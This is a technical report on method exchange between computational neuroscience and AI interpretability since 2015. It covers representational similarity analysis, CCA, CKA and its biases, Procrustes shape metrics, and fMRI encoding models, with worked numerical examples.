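# The exchange of ideas between computational neuroscience and AI interpretability since 2015

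## What do the two fields study, and why can they share methods?

Computational neuroscience uses mathematics and computer models to explain how nervous systems process information. Interpretability, a branch of AI research, explains what happens inside trained artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Although brains grew and networks are engineered, both fields face much the same problem of explaining how a very large number of simple connected parts produces behaviour that no single part accounts for. Since about 2015, researchers in each field have adopted measures, concepts and experimental designs from the other, and have sometimes reinvented what the other already had.

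The link between neuroscience and AI goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations. They wanted to describe the nervous system, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), they accidentally laid the foundation of artificial intelligence.

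### Neurons and units

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second, and in much of the brain that rate depends on what the animal is seeing, hearing or doing. A tuning curve plots this dependence for one neuron and one property of the stimulus. In the classic example, recounted in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats while recording from neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). Many of these neurons fired most for an edge at one orientation in one place, and less and less as the edge turned away from that orientation, so their tuning curves were bell-shaped.

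V1 is a cortical region, a patch of the brain's folded outer sheet whose neurons share inputs and respond to similar kinds of things. Visual signals travel from V1 through other regions, including V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Neurons in later regions respond to larger parts of the scene and to more complex shapes.

The artificial counterpart of a neuron is a unit, and a unit is just a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero:

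$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$

The output $a$ is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of an earlier layer as its input. Training sets the weights. The backpropagation algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce this error, and repeats both steps many times.

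A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so an edge detector in one corner is repeated everywhere else. AlexNet, which made the design famous in 2012, has eight layers and 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights). A transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on text cut into short pieces called tokens and holds a long list of numbers for each one. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from other tokens, and then a set of ordinary units updates the list. At the end, the network turns the last token's list into probabilities for the next token.

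These networks only loosely resemble brains. Their units do not spike, and few neuroscientists think the brain learns by the textbook form of backpropagation. Brains also contain many cell types, while a network usually repeats one kind of unit millions of times.

### What each field wants to explain

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019) describes both fields as studying how large numbers of connected elements transform representations of a stimulus, stage by stage, until the system can do something such as recognise an object. A representation here is the pattern of activity that an input produces across many neurons or units.

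The two fields have different aims. Interpretability researchers want explanations that would let them predict what a model will do in new situations, and perhaps fix faults such as invented facts or toxic output. Those in the mechanistic branch look for features, the properties of the input that a network represents, and for circuits, the connections that combine features into behaviour. Neuroscientists want to know how animals and people perceive, remember and move. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, counts explaining intelligent capacities, such as object recognition, among the long-term goals of neuroscience. On that view, a network that recognises objects is another example of what neuroscientists want to explain. It is less useful to a neuroscientist who wants to understand the mouse in particular.

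*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI researchers use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what a system computes, by what procedure, and in what physical parts. A cash register, for example, computes sums, perhaps by adding decimal digits and carrying, and its parts may be gears or silicon. He and colleagues find that most interpretability work focuses on the physical parts, and they recommend describing the behaviour properly first. Neuroscientists have not settled where to begin either. György Buzsáki has argued for starting with the hardware, because everyday words like "memory" may not match anything the brain does.

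### The table that both start from

Whatever the goal, the raw material has the same form. A neuroscientist shows an animal a set of stimuli and writes down how strongly each neuron responded. An interpretability researcher feeds a network a set of inputs and writes down the activation of each unit. Either way the result is a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron or unit. Here is a tiny one, with invented firing rates:

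| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 40 | 5 | 12 |
| Tilted edge | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Horizontal edge | 4 | 38 | 13 |

Each column shows the tuning of one neuron. Neuron 1 responds most to vertical edges, neuron 2 responds most to horizontal ones, and neuron 3 responds about equally to both. Tuning also determines how precisely a neuron signals small changes. If $f(\theta)$ is the average response to orientation $\theta$ and the spikes follow Poisson statistics (the noise of independent random events), the Fisher information, a standard measure of that precision, is $f'(\theta)^2 / f(\theta)$. The slope $f'$ is zero at the peak of the tuning curve, so a neuron carries information about small changes in orientation on the flanks of the curve but not at its peak.

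Each row of the table gives the population's pattern of responses to one stimulus, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The distances between points show which stimuli the population separates. The points for the vertical and horizontal edges are about 49 apart, and the point for the tilted edge lies between them, about 23 from one and 25 from the other.

Different sets of columns can give the same distances. Suppose one neuron's rate follows the cosine of the direction in which a bar is moving, and another's follows the sine, each around some baseline. As the direction turns through a full circle, the pair of rates traces a circle too. If these neurons are replaced by two whose preferred directions are 30 degrees further round, nearly every number in the table changes, but every distance stays the same. Researchers can therefore compare a brain with a network,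 or one animal with another, without first deciding which neuron corresponds to which unit. However, they cannot work out from the distances which neurons carry the information.

Methods move easily between the two fields mainly because the mathematics of the table is the same whether a cell or a computer produced the numbers. This is also a reason for care, because the table records only responses and leaves out the wiring, the order of events and what causes what. Kriegeskorte and Wei warn against mistaking a tuning curve, which is a description, for a mechanism.

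### What is easier in a network

How much a researcher can get beyond the table depends on the system. In March 2021 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, published a short essay on this, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Olah says he has no real knowledge of neuroscience, and lists six ways in which interpreting artificial neural networks is easier than a neuroscientist's job.

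A neuroscientist can record only a limited number of neurons responding to a limited number of stimuli, and the recordings are noisy. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit on millions of images, without noise, and return the next day to the same units in the same state. The researcher can also read the strength and sign of every connection from the file that stores the network's weights. Neuroscientists put enormous effort into connectomes, maps of which neurons connect to which, but even a complete map may not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

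An artificial network may also have far fewer distinct parts than a brain. A convolutional network copies the same weights across the image, which Olah estimates reduces the number of distinct units in its early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, a Google image network that Olah's group studied closely, have about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for people to look at each one.

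Artificial networks have two further advantages for studying cause and effect. First, researchers can start with random noise and adjust the image step by step to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit is probably not just an ear detector. The method needs extra constraints to produce legible images, and Olah concedes that these make the images harder to interpret. Second, researchers can intervene precisely, for example by silencing chosen units, which is called ablation. Ablation has removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures, and has made a game-playing program unable to detect one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Researchers can do something similar in animals by using light to control neurons, but much less precisely.

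Olah's last point is that laboratories can collaborate by studying the identical network. If one group identifies a unit as a car detector, every other group can study that same unit, whereas a neuron in a mouse is lost when the mouse dies. Olah adds that no animal has to suffer. Barrett and colleagues had made a similar list two years earlier. It included an advantage that Olah leaves out, which is that the experimenter can know every stimulus the network has received and the exact rule by which it learned.

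Some of this is out of date. The figure of 1,000 units belongs to a small image network, and a large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Outsiders can share a model as a common specimen only if its developer releases the weights, and several of the leading companies do not. A more serious problem is that complete access to a network has not been enough to understand it. Barrett and colleagues already saw this as a warning for neuroscience, and Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had made a related point in 2017 by trying neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. Exact intervention is also limited by the number of experiments it can require. *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, cites results showing that fully explaining a circuit can, in the worst case, take a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.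 A thousand units have $2^{1000}$ subsets, or about $10^{301}$.

### What brains offer in return

Olah presented the argument to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, the main computational neuroscience conference. He said that language models are easier to study than brains, so if we can't understand language models, we probably can't understand brains either. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), one attendee's account, the technical claims were right but the talk was poorly received, partly because much of the audience wanted to understand animals rather than intelligence in general.

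There are also scientific reasons to keep studying brains. One is that evolution shaped them, so a biologist can reasonably ask what a behaviour is for. Theory shows, for example, that a foraging animal does best to leave a patch of food when its intake there falls below the average for the habitat, and many species do roughly that. A network's training objective is known, whereas a brain's has to be guessed, but knowing that a model was trained to predict the next word tells us little about which abilities it acquired in training.

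Brain researchers have also spent more than a century designing experiments on systems they cannot look inside. By the 1930s, psychophysics, the measurement of perception with tightly controlled stimuli, had shown that people locate sounds partly by the tiny difference in arrival time between the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress used this finding to propose a specific neural mechanism, which anatomists and physiologists could then look for. The same style of experiment works on artificial neural networks. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures of cats with elephant skin and found that convolutional networks classified them by skin texture, a bias that ordinary accuracy scores had hidden.

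### How one idea comes to be in both fields

An idea can reach both fields by four routes, so a similarity between them does not always mean that one influenced the other.

One field may borrow a method from the other. Neuroscientists devised representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by the distances between each system's response patterns, to relate different kinds of brain measurement. Machine-learning researchers then applied it to artificial neural networks.

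It may be **reinvented**. By 2013 neuroscientists were writing about "mixed selectivity" in neurons that respond to combinations of several variables; interpretability researchers later ran into units that respond to several unrelated things, and named them "polysemantic". (A new name suggests that nobody was borrowing, though it is weak evidence.)

The two fields may share a method because both inherited it from a common source. For example, both use canonical correlation analysis, a method from statistics that finds the directions in which two sets of measurements vary together.

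*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes that neuroscientists treat language models as they treat mice and fruit flies, as complex systems that were not designed to test a theory and must be probed by experiment. An opinion piece listed in The Transmitter's *The big picture* would reserve the term "model organism" for living things, because their shared evolutionary history helps explain what researchers find in them. The objection has force. Common descent is much of what justifies generalizing from mice to humans, and language models share no such descent with either, so they may be model organisms in name only. Neuroscientists can still probe and perturb them, but cannot appeal to common descent when generalizing the results to animals or humans.

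### When a transfer counts as a success

Of these routes, only borrowing is strictly a transfer, so the first test is whether the idea came from the other field. Citations can help show this. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), a citation analysis by Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra, found that what passes from AI to neuroscience is mostly tools, and that much of what passes the other way is classical concepts. But citations record only the influences that people acknowledge, and a much-cited idea may not have led to any results.

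This report therefore judges transfers of ideas between the fields by their results. A transfer counts as productive if it gave the receiving field a method that researchers there still use, or a prediction that someone later confirmed. An apt comparison between a network and a brain does not meet this test on its own, even if it helps people think.

The hardest test for a result is surviving proper controls. Language models trained only on written text can, surprisingly, predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech. Words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds, and the models' activations reflect word length. When Toneva's group removed word-length information from a model, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

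In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "responses" in its brain using the standard analysis of the day. The analysis ran a separate test at each of thousands of points without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of one in a thousand, 10,000 tests will produce about ten false positives from noise alone. The study helped teach neuroscientists to worry about such errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Several of its main methods, including probes (simple classifiers that read a property out of a network's activity) and sparse autoencoders (which break activity down into a few features from a large learned dictionary), can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have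 learned nothing. A basic control is therefore to run the same analysis on an untrained network and see whether the finding goes away.

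## How did a brain-imaging method for comparing representations become a machine-learning tool?

Researchers can use the distances between response patterns to compare two systems whose neurons do not match. The instruments used in brain research often differ too. An electrode can record single neurons, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold many thousands of neurons.

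In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini published a procedure that works even then, representational similarity analysis (RSA):

1. Present the same $N$ stimuli to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each system separately, compute how far apart the patterns are for every pair of stimuli. The distance can be the ordinary straight-line one, or one minus the correlation between the two patterns. The result is an $N \times N$ table called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with zeros on its diagonal and $N(N-1)/2$ distinct entries.
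3. Take those entries from both matrices, in the same order, and correlate them.

Researchers often use Spearman's correlation $\rho_s$ for the last step, which replaces each distance by its rank:

$\text{RSA}(X, Y) = \rho_s(\text{RDM}_X, \text{RDM}_Y)$

The score then depends only on how the pairs rank by distance. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the matrix as capturing which distinctions between stimuli a system emphasises and which it plays down. The toolbox, written for the Matlab programming language, made the method easy for other laboratories to adopt.

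In the best-known early use, Kriegeskorte's group compared fMRI scans of people with electrode recordings from monkeys, both taken from the inferior temporal cortex while the subjects looked at pictures of animate and inanimate things. The two matrices had much the same structure, although no voxel corresponded to any recorded cell. The underlying idea was older. The review *Representational maps in the brain* traces it to psychologists who matched similarities among stimuli with similarities among internal representations, and Shimon Edelman had argued in 1998 that representing things means representing their similarities.

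### An example with three stimuli

Suppose two units respond to stimuli A, B and C with the activations in the first column below. The second column rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so each new unit is a mixture of the old ones. The third multiplies the first unit's activations by 10.

| | Original | Rotated | First unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (10, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
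| C | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (10, 1) |
| Squared distance AB | 2 | 2 | 101 |
| Squared distance AC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance BC | 1 | 1 | 100 |

As with the neurons tuned to a moving bar, the rotation leaves all the distances alone, so RSA gives a perfect score.

Multiplying one unit's activations by 10, however, changes the relative distances. A and C used to be as far apart as B and C, but now A and C are close together and B is far from both. The rank correlation between the old and new distances is 0.87, and the ordinary correlation between the squared distances is only 0.51. Yet a linear readout, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, still gives exactly the same output if its weight for that unit is divided by 10.

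Whether a measure should ignore such stretching depends on what the comparison is for. Neurons are noisy, and if the noise in each neuron is about the same size, a difference of 10 is much easier to detect than a difference of 1. Distance is then evidence of what information the rest of the brain can use. In a noiseless artificial network, the next layer can undo the stretch with no loss of information. Many comparisons of networks with brains use regression from units to neurons instead of RSA, and regression also mostly ignores the stretch. Much of the later argument in machine learning was about whether to ignore it.

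### From canonical correlation to CKA

Machine-learning researchers came to compare representations because they wanted to know whether the same network, trained twice from different random starting weights, learns the same thing. The units come out in a different order and mixed differently each time, so comparing them one by one helps little.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in each of two layers so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, producing a list of correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ that the researcher can average. Because CCA can use any weights, rotating or stretching either layer's representation doesn't change the correlations.

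Plain CCA gives equal weight to every direction in a layer, including the many in which activity hardly varies. SVCCA therefore starts with a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions by how much the activity varies along them, and keeps only enough of the top ones to account for 99% of the variance. Raghu and colleagues found that an image classifier was nearly as accurate with 25 of the resulting directions in one layer as with all 512 of the layer's dimensions. They also found that layers near the input settle into their final form earlier in training than later layers do. This suggested that training could take less computation if the program progressively stopped updating the early layers.

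A year later Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one, in a method called projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). If $h_i$ is the list of values that the $i$-th canonical direction takes across the inputs, and $z_j$ is the list of activations of unit $j$, then direction $i$ gets a weight proportional to

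$\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j \rangle|$

so a direction counts for more if it accounts for more of what the units do. Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks trained on correctly labelled pictures with networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only memorise. In the later layers, networks that had learned the real categories resembled each other more than the memorisers did. Wider networks also resembled each other more than narrow ones.

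*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that any measure that ignores every stretch gives all representations the same score when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and its responses to them are linearly independent. In the three-stimulus example, two units are enough for this to happen with CCA, because CCA first subtracts each unit's mean, which removes one dimension. Any placement of A, B and C that is not on a straight line then gets a perfect CCA score with any other such placement. This can happen in practice, because some layers of convolutional networks have more units than the training set has pictures.

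Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale but responds to stretching along single directions. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its usual, linear form, let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \dfrac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$

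where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator takes every unit in one network with every unit in the other, measures how much they vary together, and adds up the squares. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

This is a close relative of RSA, because the numerator equals another quantity:

$\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2 = \langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle$

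Here $XX^\top$ is a table of similarities between inputs, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. So linear CKA, like RSA, builds a stimulus-by-stimulus matrix for each network and then compares the matrices. CKA uses inner products where RSA uses distances, but the two are interchangeable because, if $K = XX^\top$, the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. In practice, CKA centres the data and compares the matrices by the cosine of the angle between them, whereas RSA lets the analyst choose both the distance and the type of correlation. In the three-stimulus example, CKA gives 1 for the rotation and 0.80 for the stretch.

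To choose between the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they asked which layer of another copy was most similar. The right answer should be the layer in the same position. These are the percentages that each measure got right:

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
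| SVCCA (better of two versions) | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The margin is very large, though partly specific to this kind of network. On transformers, every measure did reasonably well, and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA. The test also relies on a plausible assumption about networks, that corresponding layers should be the most similar, so it doesn't check the measure alone.

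CKA did well because it gives more weight to directions with more variance. Two networks with different initializations tend to share the few directions along which activity varies most and differ in the many along which it varies little. CCA averages over all of these directions equally, which obscures the similarity.

### What was borrowed and what was reinvented

Neither the SVCCA paper nor the PWCCA paper cites any work on RSA, but both cite a 2015 neuroscience paper by David Sussillo and colleagues that used CCA to compare a model's activity with recorded brain activity. Both methods build on CCA, which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, and so had a known precedent in neuroscience. Machine-learning researchers reinvented the problem that RSA had addressed nine years earlier. The missing citations do not prove that none of them had heard of RSA. Morcos knew of it by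 October 2018, since the review he wrote with Barrett and colleagues presents RSA alongside SVCCA and notes that it can compare artificial networks as well as brain recordings.

CKA borrows from neuroscience. Kornblith and colleagues say that the neuroscience literature on RSA inspired them, and they describe comparing similarity matrices as their key insight while crediting neuroscientists with the matrices. But researchers working on kernel methods, a family of machine-learning techniques based on similarities between examples, had already published the formula as kernel alignment. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976, and as a factor-analysis coefficient from 1951. Machine learning had its own version of RSA by 2000, when Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared small networks by correlating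 the distances between their activation patterns.

Machine learning took its strategy for comparing representations from cognitive neuroscience but got the mathematics from elsewhere. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) therefore oversimplify in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* when they write that machine learning took these measures largely as they stood. The transfer has still been useful. Linear CKA became machine learning's preferred measure within about three years, and researchers still use it. Neuroscientists have since adopted CKA too, and now apply it to brain scans.

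### High scores for unlike systems

Two systems can get a high score, which is meant to show that they represent things alike, even when they represent them very differently. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which two systems receive the same stimuli, with each stimulus described by two numbers. One system compares stimuli by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. Stimuli at (1, 1) and (3, 3) are therefore well apart for the first system but identical for the second.

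The simulated stimuli formed four clusters, standing for birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles. With a test set of birds and bicycles, stimuli at a small angle to each other also happened to be close together, and the two systems' matrices were highly correlated. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. With dogs and aeroplanes, a small angle no longer went with a short distance, and the correlation was low. They call that change a modulation effect, because only the choice of stimuli had changed. They found the same problems with brain recordings from earlier experiments, and argue that the nested categories in commonly used picture sets (animals, then mammals, then dogs) make misleadingly high scores likely.

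RSA's defenders can reply that the score in the bird and bicycle case is correct, because the two arrangements are alike for those stimuli and RSA measures nothing more. Dujmović and colleagues grant that careful authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar arrangements. But in published papers, researchers have also drawn conclusions about how the brain's representations arise, and the example shows that the score alone cannot support this. Testing on several stimulus sets, chosen so that rival explanations predict different arrangements, would help much more than a higher score on one set.

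Measurement can also create false similarity. Blood flow responds to neural activity over several seconds, so fMRI responses to successive stimuli overlap, and researchers use regression to separate them. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (*Representational structure or task structure?*, 2019) showed that this step adds spurious structure to the similarity matrix. They proposed a Bayesian method that estimates the matrix directly and reduces this bias.

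CKA has a related problem with small samples, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. If two tables of random numbers have few stimuli and a huge number of units, CKA approaches 1, although neither table contains any information. Each distance between stimuli adds up contributions from so many units that the random variation averages out, leaving all the stimuli in each table nearly the same distance apart. The two similarity matrices therefore match. This is a particular risk in neuroscience, where an experiment may have thousands of voxels and only a few dozen stimuli.

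### Low scores for like systems, and dominant directions

CKA succeeds at matching layers because it weights directions by variance, but this weighting also causes most of its failures. If one direction carries nearly all the variance in both networks, CKA effectively measures only whether that direction is the same in both.

An example came from Google. Researchers there had noticed that in very deep or wide image networks, CKA showed a large block of consecutive layers as nearly identical. One could easily conclude that those layers were doing nothing. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small group of pictures that produced enormous activations. In one network these pictures all had blue backgrounds, and in an identical network with a different starting point they had white ones.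 When the researchers left out the 10% of pictures with the strongest effect, the block disappeared in all three networks they checked, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. The pattern was a real property of the networks, since plain blue images set off the same layers even more strongly. But it concerned a few pictures and said little about how the layers treated the rest. (Two of the three authors had led the work on SVCCA and on CKA, so the measures' inventors found this fault themselves.)

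The same sensitivity can make identical representations look unrelated. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of activations, made a copy, and moved a single point in the copy further and further away. They proved that CKA between the original and the copy then tends to

$\dfrac{1}{n-1} \cdot \dfrac{\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average } \lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}$

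where $n$ is the number of inputs, $\hat{x}$ is the original position of the moved point, and $D$ is roughly the number of dimensions that the activity fills. With 10,000 inputs, a typical point and $D = 100$, the score falls towards 0.001, although 9,999 of the 10,000 points have not moved. They also showed that shifting a whole group of points can reduce CKA while leaving the same dividing plane, with the same margins, between two classes. The next layer can ignore such a shift entirely if its weights are perpendicular to it.

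Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding strong, task-irrelevant random activity to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$ at most, where $k$ is the number of dimensions that the representation fills and $P$ is the number of data points.

CKA also misses changes that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted low-variance directions from a network's activations. CKA barely changed, even when the deletion made a probe much less accurate at reading a property from the activations. A high CKA score therefore suggests that two networks' activations are similar along the directions of largest variation, not that the networks do the same thing. Ding and colleagues also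 found that common measures disagree about whether networks with different starting points learn similar representations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) treats measures of activations separately from functional measures, which compare networks' outputs.

### Repairs

Neuroscientists mainly corrected how the distances are estimated. Noise makes any two measured patterns differ, so the distance between them is positive even if the true patterns are identical. To correct for this, researchers measure everything at least twice and multiply the differences from separate runs. Suppose two stimuli evoke the same pattern, but noise makes the measured difference (0.3, −0.2) in the first run and (−0.1, −0.25) in the second. The ordinary squared distance in the first run is $0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$. Multiplying across the runs gives $-0.03 + 0.05 = 0.02$, which is much closer to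 the true value of zero. The noise is independent between runs, so over many repetitions the products average out to the true squared distance. The usual version, called the crossnobis distance, also gives less weight to noisy channels and allows for noise that neighbouring channels share.

These corrections are tedious to program, but rsatoolbox, a free Python package from the RSA community, now includes them. It accepts fMRI, electrical recordings from the scalp, spikes and the activations of artificial networks. It also estimates how much a result would vary with other people and other stimuli, which matters because of the modulation effect. Interpretability researchers need the distance correction less, because most networks give the same activations every time a stimulus is repeated, but they need the estimate of variation across stimuli just as much.

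A similar remedy for CKA's small-sample bias is to use a different estimator of the same quantity, one that does not drift towards 1 for random data. This estimator does not protect against dominant pictures, which still affected the results when Nguyen and colleagues used it in their study of the blocks. Another correction, for both RSA and CKA, uses regression to remove the part of the similarity that the raw inputs already explain.

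Shape metrics are a more thorough redesign. Alex Williams, a computational neuroscientist whom the CKA paper thanks for comments, proposed them in 2021 with colleagues including Kornblith. One of their complaints was that CKA does not yield a proper distance. Suppose one network represents only the colour of a picture, another only its shape, and a third both equally strongly, with colour and shape unrelated across the pictures. The third network has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the others, which have a CKA of 0 with each other. If we take one minus CKA as the distance, the first two networks are 1 apart, but the route between them through the third is only $0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58$. With a proper distance, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and methods that cluster or average networks can go wrong when this rule is broken.

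The basic shape metric, the Procrustes distance, avoids this. It rotates or reflects one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible, and then measures what is left over:

$d(X, Y) = \min_Q \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F$

where $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. In the words of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which tests the idea that different networks converge on one representation of the world, two representations count as similar if one fits onto the other "with small residual". Procrustes also depends less on the largest directions. If two networks share one direction with strength 10 and another with strength 1, CKA counts the first 100 times as much as the second, because it squares the strengths, and Procrustes counts it 10 times as much. Newer proposals continue in this line: *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations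 on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) takes account of the curved surfaces on which activity may lie.

By 2023 there were so many measures that a large group from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning wrote *Getting aligned on representational alignment*. Ilia Sucholutsky led the group, and Kornblith was again a co-author. They complained that the fields kept rediscovering each other's results, as had happened when CCA and RSA came to do the same job. They proposed a common vocabulary for three kinds of work: measuring how well two systems' representations agree, bringing them into a shared space, and making them agree better. This may prevent some future reinvention, but which measure is right still depends on which differences one cares about.

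### Does the choice of measure matter?

Recent comparisons suggest that the choice between RSA and CKA often matters less than the debate about it implies. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared artificial networks with individual brain regions in scans of people viewing scenes. RSA and CKA scores correlated at 0.91 across regions, and both measures gave the same main finding. CKA gave higher scores to an object-responsive region on the side of the visual cortex and lower scores to early visual areas, as expected, since it gives more weight to dominant directions.

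*Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains mathematically why the two measures usually rise and fall together. They use the same underlying directions but weight them differently, and redundant features increase the disagreement. It also shows that a linear CKA near 1 guarantees high Procrustes similarity and good prediction by regression, but that good prediction by regression does not guarantee a high CKA. Two studies of the same brain and network can therefore reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

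Khaous and Wisniewski tested how well 27 representations of speech, from trained models to untrained controls, reproduced a standard map of vowels in fifteen languages. The map places each vowel according to the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Phoneticians have used it since the 1950s and can compute it from a recording without a neural network, so it provided a known right answer. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with correlations between rankings of 0.94 to 0.97. Some of that agreement arose because every measure separates trained networks from untrained ones. Without the controls, the correlations for the remaining 16 representations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

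The choice of vowels mattered more. Trained speech models beat simple descriptions of the sound spectrum by about 0.05 on the RSA scale. If two analysts each picked five English vowel categories at random, their estimates of that gap would differ by 0.15 on average. Even the ranking of the 16 representations was unreliable with so few categories. Rankings from two random sets of five correlated at only 0.31, compared with 0.84 when fourteen categories were used.

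Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 also raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by 0.03, so coarse categories favor weak models. The common practice of reporting each network's best layer accounted for nearly half of the trained models' reported lead, because it gives a deep network many chances to score well and a simple baseline only one. Khaous and Wisniewski tested the effect of category choice only on vowels, but it is the same weakness that Dujmović and colleagues found with pictures and brains. They recommend that researchers list every category they compared, because none of the summary statistics they tried could replace the list.

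## If a network predicts brain activity, does it explain the brain?

RSA and CKA give one score for how similarly two systems arrange a set of stimuli. Neuroscientists often want to know, more specifically, whether a network's activations can predict how strongly a particular neuron or voxel will respond to a new stimulus. They test this with an encoding model, a regression from the network's activations to the brain's responses. Many networks can predict these responses, and researchers have argued for more than a decade about what that proves.

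### From activations to a score

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) applies the usual procedure to fMRI scans of people listening to stories:

1. Run the text of the stories through a language model and save the activations of one layer at each moment $i$, as a list of numbers $x_i$.
2. For each voxel, use most of the stories (93 to 98 per person) to find weights $w$ for which the weighted sum $w \cdot x_i$ comes close to the measured response $y_i$. A layer has thousands of activations, so ordinary regression would fit the noise. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights, and minimises $\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. The researchers tried 20 values of $\lambda$ between 10 and $10^8$, and for each voxel kept the one that worked best within the training stories.
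3. Predict the responses to three stories that played no part in the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the measurements.

Even a perfect model's predictions would not reach a correlation of 1 with measured brain activity, because the measurements contain noise. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could get. Suppose a voxel's responses to two playings of the same story correlate at 0.36. Then 36% of the variance is repeatable signal, and a perfect model would correlate with a single playing at $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. A model that scores 0.45 has reached 75% of the ceiling. Squaring that ratio shows that it has explained 56% of the explainable variance. Papers report both kinds of figure, so it helps to check which one a paper is quoting.

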